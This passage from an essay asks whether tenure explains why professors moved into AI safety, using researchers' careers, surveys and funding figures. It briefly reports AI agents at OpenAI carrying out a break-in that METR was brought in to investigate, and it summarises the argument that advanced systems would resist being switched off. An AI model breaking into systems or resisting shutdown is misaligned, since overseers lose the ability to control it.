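But Bengio's post was as secure in 2019, when he read the book and carried on as before, as it was in 2023, so tenure can't explain why he moved when he did. It may have let him move without putting his career at risk, but his Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, could have done that too.

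Bengio could point to new facts, which should make changing direction less embarrassing, but he also wrote that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore how others could misuse his research. The senior managers in Prendergast and Stole's model would try to avoid such an admission. Bengio found the admission painful and suspected that the same pain leads other researchers to dismiss the risks.

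Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also turned towards AI without leaving the university, though he came from a much more distant field.

### Leave as a trial period

In a June 2022 blog post, *OpenAI!*, Scott Aaronson announced that he would take a year's leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI. During the leave, he planned to spend 30 percent of his time running the university's Quantum Information Center and supervising his students. He planned to return to quantum computing full-time afterward. Asked whether he was too old to learn AI, he answered that he would be doing the same kind of theory as always, "just applied to a new domain".

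Aaronson added AI safety to his research topics with little disruption. He still had to cancel a course that students were waiting for, and he wrote that those students "gave me more pause than anything else".

Aaronson had known since about 2005 of people worried about AI risk, but he had kept away from them, partly because he couldn't see what anyone could usefully do. When critics accused him of waiting until the subject was respectable, he agreed that he had waited until he could point to systems such as GPT-3 to justify the move. He thought it sensible to enter a fringe topic only once it had a path into the mainstream, because he could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against opposition from mainstream science. He acknowledged that this reasoning might be self-serving.

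Aaronson's case is close to the opposite of what the job-security argument predicts. By 2022 he had been a senior professor for years, with as much protection as a university can give, yet he still waited for a good answer to sceptical colleagues. He was also drawn in by a technical question he thought he might be able to answer. Having such a question was the main condition he had set in advance for joining. Another influence was his former student Paul Christiano, who had brought ideas from complexity theory into AI safety years earlier.

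The year became two, according to the World Science Festival's *Scott Aaronson*. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson then announced a grant to build a group of students and postdocs in Texas working on AI alignment. He already had two doctoral students on the subject. Good Ventures, which funded the grant, lists it as $1.65 million over three years, five and a half times the median grant at large American research universities. He was still applying for quantum computing grants, but with little confidence, because the National Science Foundation was facing cuts. If those applications fail, the balance of his group could shift towards safety even if he never decides to move his main programme.

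David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto was working on an area of deep learning in February 2022, when Gates interviewed him for *Interview with David Duvenaud*. He traced his interest in the subject to the website of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. In June 2023 he joined Anthropic, an AI company, where, according to his CV, he spent 16 months leading a team of five that built safety evaluations. *David Duvenaud*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, calls this a sabbatical and adds that he now works mainly on how to keep states and institutions serving human interests once AI can do most human work.

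In the summary of an interview recorded in August 2025, Wilbin reports Duvenaud's view that people could lose control of the future even if AI systems faithfully obey their operators. Duvenaud put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent. No company seems to need research on this risk for its products, but a tenured professor can choose it without asking an employer. Of the choices made in the twelve careers, these later ones are the most likely to have been made easier by tenure. Tenure is less likely to have made Duvenaud's first move easier, since Anthropic was hiring people to do that work.

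Some professors work for a university and an AI company at the same time. The University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* announced five-year chairs for Duvenaud and Roger Grosse while both were working at Anthropic. Grosse said that academia was good for asking "more fundamental questions" that might not be on a company's critical path but could help safety work at many organisations. Samuel Bowman of New York University and Boaz Barak of Harvard were also established academics when they took up safety work at AI companies. Gillian Hadfield, who has a project on alignment through debate, is on leave from Toronto and at another university, Johns Hopkins, according to the Canadian research organisation CIFAR.

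### A Fields medallist and thirty mathematicians

The most recent case is Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at Toronto who won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at the press conference afterwards that he would join OpenAI to work on safety. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reported that he was leaving the university. But Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, wrote that he had taken leave, and the podcast TOE called the departure temporary, so he probably still has a post to return to.

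Tsimerman was interested in AI safety before he won the Fields Medal. He co-wrote a paper in 2025 on the ways AI could kill most or all of humanity, and Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that his concern had grown over a decade. Earlier medallists tended to turn to unfamiliar subjects after the prize, and the medal may have made it easier for Tsimerman to leave mathematics.

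Tsimerman also has a reason to move that earlier entrants lacked. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* quotes his prediction that AI will "make being a mathematician not a profession anymore". The worked example comparing a known line of research with a new one assumed that the known line would keep its success rate. If AI takes over theorem-proving, that rate falls for every mathematician at once, tenured or not, and a new line becomes worth trying even for someone near the top of the old field. Tenure would then give them the security either to retrain or to carry on as before.

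In September 2026 Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, where he is a co-founder and the scientific director. It plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, starting in January 2027, to learn the existing theory and work with AI developers. Coefficient Giving, which funds much AI safety research, has provided an initial $10 million. Even if the institute spent all of that on the first 30 people, it would be about $333,000 each, well below the yearly sum that Myers estimated it takes to get a biomedical scientist to make a much smaller change in research direction. However, a semester away does not commit mathematicians to changing fields.

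There seems to be demand for this sort of entry. The University of Sydney's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, a programme held in late 2025, was set up on the premise that many mathematicians want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point into the subject". This matches Aaronson's condition that he have a question he could work on. The institute will also produce a known group of faculty who tried the subject, which the individual stories can't provide. Recording who applied, who had tenure and what everyone was working on three years later would take very little effort.

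### Giving up a secure post

Daniel Murfet writes in MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* that he was a professional mathematician at the University of Melbourne, working on algebraic geometry, logic and most recently statistical learning theory. In early 2025, he writes, he "left academia to direct research at Timaeus", an AI safety organisation. Timaeus uses algebraic geometry to study how training data shapes what a neural network learns, so he could still use his earlier expertise. The Sydney programme still listed him under Melbourne that November, but he may have kept an affiliation or the listing may have been out of date.

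Murfet moved from geometry into learning theory while he had the protection of a permanent post, then gave up that post to do more AI safety work. His second move is hard to explain if job security is simply what lets academics take up AI safety, since we would then expect him to keep the post. Tenure could still have helped him make the first move and hindered the second. His record alone can't show whether it did, because nobody knows what he would have worked on with a five-year contract.

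Resignations are also limited evidence of what other professors would do, because the people who resign are those who value security least or care about the subject most. A colleague with a mortgage and a milder interest would be right not to copy them. Murfet argued in an online comment that safety research would not speed up by several orders of magnitude without a significant number of existing academics, labs and students from related fields. Most of those academics would have to enter the field in a way that requires them to give up less than they would by resigning.

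The value of what he gave up also depends on the country. *Proposed cuts at ACU threaten work on Safe AI*, a letter in Pearls and Irritations, protested against a plan at Australian Catholic University to cut the posts of nearly every academic who worked on ethical AI, including philosophers who had worked with the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. A continuing academic post can disappear in a reorganisation, although this letter describes only a proposal and was written by opponents of it.

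### Choosing the subject before tenure

David Krueger, Jacob Steinhardt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell took up AI safety as students, so they did not have to change direction in mid-career. The field was small then, and most professors thought little of it. In 2016, Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda, with five others. The same year Hadfield-Menell, then a student of Russell's, was the lead author of a paper on machines that learn what a person wants by working with that person. All three later became professors, at Montreal, Berkeley and MIT respectively.

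Job insecurity did not stop these three, and students also made up most of the early entrants to neural network research. But all three succeeded. Students who wrote a thesis on alignment in 2016 and never found a faculty job don't appear in lists of professors, and there may have been more of them than there were successes.

Grosse falls in between. While still an assistant professor, he said in the Future of Life Institute's *Roger Grosse* that his research had mainly been about understanding and improving neural networks, and that he intended to focus on safety as much as he could. Now an associate professor, he writes on his University of Toronto page that he is applying his knowledge of deep learning to alignment. He stated his interest in safety publicly before he had tenure, so tenure did not create it, but it may have affected how far he acted on it. The dates of his papers could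 show whether the share about safety rose before his promotion or only after it.

Krueger, Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell and Grosse came from machine learning, whereas Tegmark, Tsimerman and Murfet came from physics and mathematics and were established before they moved. This pattern is consistent with the idea that only moves from distant fields are risky before tenure. However, these seven people are a poor test because they were chosen for being well known. Mathematicians also take longer than machine learning students to come across AI safety, which could also explain the pattern.

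### Whether anyone credits tenure

Bengio and Aaronson explained their decisions at length, and neither mentioned tenure. Tsimerman didn't mention it either in the reasons he gave to Be Giant and BetaKit. Their reasons were that AI had improved faster than they expected and that there was now work to do in AI safety.

An academic's failure to mention tenure is weak evidence that it didn't matter, since people seldom list conditions they take for granted. A professor who has had a permanent job for 20 years may not think to cite it. Duvenaud did bring up tenure in his interview with Wiblin, but that was two years after he had started at Anthropic, so the remark is a poor guide to what influenced him in 2023.

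The timing of these moves is more informative than what the records leave out. Russell, Bengio, Aaronson and Tsimerman had all held senior posts for years before they moved into AI safety, so their job security, which had not changed, can be only part of the explanation. Three of them pointed to a change in AI itself.

### Company posts and dismissal

A professor who moves to a company to gain access to its models loses the right to a hearing before dismissal. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, October 9, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of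 its near-term interests. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its own AI agents.

In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that conduct like theirs had been normal a month earlier and that remaining staff could no longer tell what was acceptable. They also mentioned rumours about a memo to the board, which nobody had raised with them, so they "had no chance to respond".

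Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the three dismissals were fair. Tenured professors in the same position should have received written charges and a hearing first. A university might still have dismissed the three, but they would have known the charges against them.

Companies can also reassign people in safety roles or disband their teams. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, as head of its Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, and moved him to work on AI reasoning. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes the July 2026 departure of OpenAI's head of safety as the latest in a long line of exits and disbanded teams. Hinton, who had already retired from Toronto, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

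Professors have still moved to industry. Tsimerman told the Toronto Star that for him the best place to work on safety was inside a machine learning lab, and Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must be in industry to study the most advanced models. Tenure doesn't provide that access, but it gives professors on leave a post to return to, so they can disagree with the company at less risk to their careers than someone who has resigned. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who had come to OpenAI from another AI company, a government institute and a nonprofit, had no such post to return to.

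### The missing denominator

Seven of the twelve academics in the table had tenure when they moved. Readers can infer almost nothing from this about whether tenure helped without knowing how many academics with and without tenure could have moved but didn't.

Take an invented faculty of 1,000, of whom 600 have tenure. Fifty move into AI safety, and 35 of the fifty are tenured. A list of movers would be 70 percent tenured and would look like strong support for job security. The actual rates are 35 out of 600, or 5.8 percent, for tenured academics and 15 out of 400, or 3.8 percent, for the rest. If the same fifty people had come from a faculty with 800 tenured members, the comparison would reverse:

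| | 600 of 1,000 tenured | 800 of 1,000 tenured |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured academics who move | 35 of 600 (5.8%) | 35 of 800 (4.4%) |
| Untenured academics who move | 15 of 400 (3.8%) | 15 of 200 (7.5%) |
| Tenured academics who stay put | 94% | 96% |

The same movers appear in both columns. Nearly all the tenured academics in each column stay where they are, so even a real advantage for tenure would not explain most of their behaviour.

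A count of 1,000 people would also be too small. With the rates in the first column, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in seven. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require roughly 3,300 academics, even before allowing for age, field or reputation.

None of the career records described here includes the total number of academics who could have moved. A proper count would start from complete staff lists, like those that Tripodi and colleagues used, extended to the present. It would also have to include academics who left for companies and compare moves per year spent with tenure and on the tenure track, because a professor can spend 30 years with tenure but only six on the tenure track, and so has five times as long to move while tenured. The results would depend heavily on how a move is dated. Grosse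 was untenured when he stated his intention to move, but perhaps tenured by the time safety became his main work.

The twelve are also an unrepresentative sample. People become known for moving into AI safety because they were already famous or because they wrote about the move, so the sample would miss a professor who quietly added two safety papers in 2021. Five of the twelve had posts at Toronto. Tenure can't explain that cluster, because every large North American university offers it. Toronto's long history in machine learning might explain it, as might the presence of colleagues who had already made the move.

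## Why most tenured researchers stayed out of AI safety: surveys, interviews and funding calls

Surveys and interviews of AI researchers in general include people who stayed out of AI safety, while academics who moved into the field can explain only their own decisions. Few of these studies record who has tenure, so most can't measure its effect directly. They can still show whether researchers had reasons to stay out that a secure job would not remove.

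### Interviews with 97 AI researchers

In February and March 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about advanced AI for 40 to 60 minutes each. In these interviews, described in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022), Gates asked whether two arguments seemed valid. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment.

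| Answer to the question about working on alignment | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Already working on it | 3 |
| Interested in long-term safety, with reservations | 13 |
| No | 35 |
| No recorded answer | 46 |

Gates asked only 55 people the question, so most of the 46 never heard it. Of the 51 who gave a clear answer, 69 percent said no. The true share was probably higher, because Gates tended not to ask people who rejected the arguments or thought human-level AI would never arrive, to avoid annoying them. Counting everyone Gates didn't ask as a no would raise the share to 83 percent.

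The answers were only loosely related to how much sympathy researchers had for the arguments about risk, although Gates had expected them to reflect it. Gates now suspects that many people thought they were being asked whether they were free to take on an alignment project close to their existing research. They also had to guess what such a project would involve, and some thought it meant ethics. A researcher could therefore find the arguments convincing and still answer "no" because they had no room for another project.

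Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers five or six months later, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 12 said it had led them to do anything new at work. None of the 12 had expressed interest in working on alignment, though if all 13 of the interested researchers replied, this would happen by chance about one time in ten. Stated interest was at best a poor guide to action, which is consistent with the gap between what scientists say about changing direction and what they do when they apply for grants.

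Established researchers seemed no less open to the arguments than others. People who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index, which reflects both how many papers a researcher has published and how often they are cited. Researchers at higher-ranked universities tended to be more sympathetic, and more senior researchers were more likely to have heard of AI safety and alignment. Academics were slightly more willing than industry researchers to work on alignment, and willingness did not vary with h-index. Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance. Still, ignorance of the subject probably does not explain why senior researchers stayed out of it.

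Gates reports no comparison by tenure. All three people who already worked on alignment were academics, but three is too few to show whether tenure affected who worked on it.

### Whether researchers take the risk seriously

The survey with the most direct question about safety research is from October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals the year before. They asked how much society should prioritise research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, compared with now. Seventy percent said more or much more, up from 49 percent in 2016.

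Researchers can want more work on AI safety without wanting to do it themselves. Grace and colleagues also asked about the problem, described by Stuart Russell, that an advanced system may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. About 54 percent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other AI problems.

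This is the best evidence that many researchers are satisfied with their present work. Someone who considers a problem important but difficult, and no more urgent than their own, has little reason to change direction, whatever their contract. As in the worked example, they don't expect the new line of research to beat the known one. About 55 percent of those who answered another question thought that concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

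Seniority made little difference to how people saw the danger:

| Group | Share giving at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 58% |
| More than 1,000 citations | 59% |
| More than 10,000 citations | 56% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 55% |
| At least 20 years in their current field | 48% |

Only the people who had spent 20 years in one field differ slightly from the rest, and they may have the most invested in it. Academics and industry researchers gave the same median probability, 5 percent. Senior researchers' views of the risk therefore explain little of any difference between them and junior researchers in moving into AI safety. But the low probabilities both groups gave may help explain why so few in either group moved.

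These breakdowns show how large respondents think the risk is, not how much safety research they want. On the latter, Gates looked at an analysis of the 2022 edition of the survey, in which early-career researchers seemed somewhat keener than others on more safety research. This does not fit the idea that people with secure jobs are the most willing to support an unusual subject, though the difference could easily reflect age.

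*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. In mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers, 77 percent of them in universities or research organisations, what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3.4 percent of the answers were about existential risk, and 4.0 percent were about alignment and control. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up at least twice as often. Most respondents (87 percent) said that AI's benefits were at least as large as its risks.

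The two surveys are compatible, because a person can put the chance of human extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about fake news. But a researcher's biggest worry may affect their choice of topic more than their full list of worries does. A professor who wants to reduce the harms of AI and worries most about misinformation will probably study misinformation.

Both groups of researchers also had a point of view. O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks, and two funders of AI safety work paid for the survey by Grace and colleagues. The surveys' response rates were only about 8 and 15 percent, and Grace and colleagues found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely than average to reply.

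Neither survey was of professors, but Grace and colleagues mention a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, in which 72 percent were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17 percent were pessimistic. An optimistic professor could still work on safety, but would probably feel less pressure to.

Much seems to depend on whether a researcher expects human-level AI. Gates found that researchers rarely worried about the risk unless they did, and about 30 of the 97 said at some point in the interview that such AI would never come. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 5 percent of those who thought human-level AI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't think it inevitable.

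These beliefs have changed fast. In the 2022 survey, AI authors gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved to 2047. AI systems have improved a great deal since, so all these surveys are better evidence about why researchers stayed out in the past than about why they stay out now. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35 percent said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain, but disbelief in the risk has probably become a weaker explanation for why researchers stay out.

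### Whether there is a problem to work on

A researcher who accepts the risk may still see nothing useful to do about it, which kept Scott Aaronson away from AI safety for years. Gates similarly concluded from the interviews that people trying to interest AI researchers in alignment should offer concrete projects close to the researchers' existing work. Gates thinks general arguments are less likely to persuade researchers to add a project, and distinguishes adding a project from changing research direction completely.

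Lists of such projects now exist. For *Expert Survey* (2025), 53 specialists rated 105 areas of technical AI safety and security research by importance and by how much progress seemed possible. According to its summary, the most promising areas included tests for specific dangerous abilities, the study of how abilities emerge as models grow, and better oversight of AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a longer document that dozens of researchers from universities and companies helped write. Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark sat on its steering committee.

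With 105 areas to choose from, most machine learning professors could probably find one near their own work. Someone who studies how performance improves with the size of a model would hardly need to retrain. A physicist would have more trouble, and so would a professor whose speciality is optimisation or computer vision, if Gates's impression is right that people in those subfields were less interested in alignment. (Gates distrusts the data on subfields.)

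The lists don't show which problems are worth ten years of work. The introduction to *Expert Survey* gives "considerable uncertainty" about the value of different research directions as a reason for doing the survey, and 53 people's ratings can only partly reduce that uncertainty. Tenure should help a professor who sees several workable problems but can't tell which will succeed. Manso modelled this situation, in which protection from early failure makes it easier to try one and find out. A professor who sees no workable problem gains nothing from that protection, so if job security works this way, it should have begun to matter more as the lists appeared.

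### Computing power, model access and slow publishing

Training one of the most advanced models in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer. No university laboratory can pay for that. Less than ten years earlier, a handful of chips would have been enough to train a language model.

Lack of computing power explains why universities lost their lead in AI, but it explains less well why professors chose other AI topics over safety. A professor who stays in computer vision or language processing can't train a leading model either. The shortage keeps people out of safety only if safety research needs more computing power than their current work. Some safety research does, such as training large models in different ways and comparing how they behave. But theory and philosophy need hardly any, and researchers can run many tests on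 smaller models or through the public versions of large ones.

The same applies to access to the latest models, which Krueger gave as a reason researchers feel they must work in industry. According to Transformer, access also varies within companies, and some employees report having little more access than academics have. The belief that serious work happens only in companies may therefore discourage professors more than the actual difference in access does. Professors would find that difference hard to judge, since outsiders can't easily see what a company's staff can use.

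Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that academic publication is slow. He said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world." But machine learning professors already post papers online before review, so changing topic would make little difference to their speed. The delay matters most to people who think human-level AI is only a couple of years away. It could explain why some people already convinced that AI safety was important avoided universities, but not why a tenured professor who expects a normal career stayed in computer vision.

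AI safety's reputation probably kept some professors away. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared academics' attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion." That attitude has softened, though. Saphra also called safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

### Money and how academics respond to it

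American government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment, so most organisations in the field rely on donors who worry about advanced AI. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the effects of transformative AI, including nonprofits, universities and individual researchers. That would pay for about 680 university projects at $300,000 each, the median grant at large American research universities. It must have funded far fewer, because a good part of the money went to organisations outside universities.

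Other funders have also invited applications, including the UK AI Security Institute through its Alignment Project, OpenAI through its 2023 fast grants, and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. A large number of applicants doesn't necessarily mean that professors are eager to move. For example, if 1,000 people applied and 100 got grants, 900 of the applicants might be students, nonprofit staff and people who already work on safety, and another 40 might be untenured faculty. Only 60 would then be tenured professors new to the subject, and at the average success rate six of them would get grants.

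Even among the 60, some would be describing their existing work in the funder's terms rather than changing direction. To find out whether money was the obstacle, a funder could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Money was not the obstacle if both groups were about equally likely to be working on safety three years later, but it probably was if all the unsuccessful applicants had returned to their old subjects. Recording tenure at the time of application would also show whether tenured applicants were more likely to carry on without the grant.

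Academics do respond to funding when the new subject is close to their own. In 2024, Saphra and a co-author wrote about colleagues in language processing who had taken up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network produces its results. They explained the attraction with some irony: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." None of those reasons has much to do with job security. The move fits Myers's finding that closeness to past work matters more than money, because interpreting language models is similar to the work of people who already build them.

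Demand also comes from students. Applications to the MATS training programme rose about twentyfold in three years. There are too few people who can supervise, and *Expert Survey* likewise describes a shortage of researchers with the necessary skills. A professor who wants to enter the field should therefore have no difficulty finding interested students.

### The argument over academic incentives

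Some people in AI safety doubt that the field needs professors at all. In a discussion under the forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety*, both sides argued mainly about what universities reward. The post argued that AI safety should become a respected academic field because writing for peer review forces people to solve a definite problem and because universities have the experts and mentors. It also said that a lack of well-defined problems was keeping very good researchers away.

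The critics replied that academics have to publish, so they choose problems they can solve soon on today's systems and leave the hardest questions about future systems unanswered. One wrote that academia might solve alignment in 100 years when "we need it in 10." Another thought universities suited only some projects and people. This commenter considered existing faculty well placed to do safety research where they were, but thought an endowed chair in the subject might change little, because the university could spend the money on work its professors already planned to do and mention "safety" in the press release. That worry is reasonable, since most professors in the survey by Myers and Tham would use a large unrestricted grant to expand their current work.

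Both sides cited examples from interpretability. The sceptics pointed out that small teams at companies had made much of the recent progress in analysing how networks work internally. Their opponents answered that two of the best-known methods for explaining a model's individual predictions came from universities. A few successes are weak evidence of whether companies or universities are the better setting on average, particularly since companies have more computing power.

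*We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a 2023 post, predicted that universities would soon provide a growing share of safety research. Its author, a doctoral student in Amsterdam, knew of one faculty member there who was planning a course that would include the oversight of advanced AI, and four others who were starting to read about the risks. Commenters expected academics to favour subjects such as making models robust against attack. One explained that computer science conferences look for papers that either show that something works or explain something already observed. Research on systems that don't exist yet can rarely do either, and the commenter could not see how a student would write a dissertation on it.

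Tenured professors can go some years without publishing, so they should be the academics best placed to take on the questions the critics care about. But most of them work through doctoral students, who need papers to get their next job. A conscientious supervisor will steer students towards problems they can publish on, so the pressure to publish still shapes the group's research even when the professor has tenure. Theorists and philosophers who work alone are freer from this pressure.

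If professors enter AI safety mainly through robustness and similar topics, tenured researchers may seem to have stayed out partly because some people define the field narrowly enough to exclude those topics.

### Professors who left for companies

Some of the professors who might have moved into AI safety had already left universities by the time the field grew. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that many AI professors, including some with tenure, left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018.

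Most of these departures happened before companies had large safety teams, so few of the professors were moving into safety work. The departures may still have reduced the number of academics who entered the field later. The professors who left had shown they were willing to make a big change, and those who stayed were, on average, probably more attached to their posts and existing research. A survey of tenured professors in 2023 would then find them reluctant to change direction partly because the most mobile had left, regardless of any effect of tenure itself.

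Companies attract researchers with money and computing power but restrict what they may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A tenured professor can publish an unwelcome result about any company's model, so tenure gives someone who wants to do that kind of research a reason to enter AI safety without leaving the university.

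### Why the timing matters

Tenure alone does not explain when professors moved into AI safety. Between 2015 and 2023, the subject went from one that most academics dismissed to one that many took seriously, but tenure in the United States changed little apart from a slow fall in the share of faculty who had it.

In surveys of AI authors, support for giving safety research more priority had already reached 68 percent in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and rose only two points in the following year. Expectations of when human-level AI would arrive shifted more after ChatGPT. By the summer of 2022, it had become obvious that large language models did not automatically do what their users wanted, and that fixing this was worth a lot of money. Many researchers took up alignment for that practical reason without accepting that AI could cause human extinction, though in 2021 and 2022 a growing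 number of professors began to fear extinction too.

Tenure could still affect who acts once they are persuaded. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that the share of academics who are persuaded grows tenfold, and that at both dates a persuaded academic with tenure is twice as likely to move as one without:

| | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Academics persuaded that they should work on safety | 2% | 20% |
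| Persuaded academics with tenure who move | 10% | 10% |
| Persuaded academics without tenure who move | 5% | 5% |
| All tenured academics who move | 0.2% | 2% |
| All untenured academics who move | 0.1% | 1% |

Persuasion explains all of the tenfold rise, and tenure explains all of the difference between the two groups. Tenure would seem irrelevant to a historian who looked only at the dates, but it doubled the number of tenured academics who moved. In 2023, 98 percent of tenured academics still did not move. Most were never persuaded, and 90 percent of those who were had some other reason not to move.

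The ratio between the two groups probably changed over time. If tenure mainly protects people who take up a disreputable subject, it should have mattered most around 2015 and much less by 2023, when an assistant professor could work on safety without alarming a tenure committee. Plate tectonics followed that pattern, with very senior scientists taking it up first. If tenure helps mainly by giving people time to learn a new field without publishing much, the ratio should have fallen less, especially among researchers from distant fields.

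Telling these possibilities apart requires data on both what academics believed and what they worked on. Gates's interviews come close, because they recorded whether people accepted the arguments and whether they later did anything new. But only 12 people did something new, too few to compare those with and without tenure. Grace and colleagues surveyed far more people and promised them anonymity. A future edition of their survey could ask respondents whether they have tenure, how persuaded they are, and what share of their research is on safety now and what share was three years ago.
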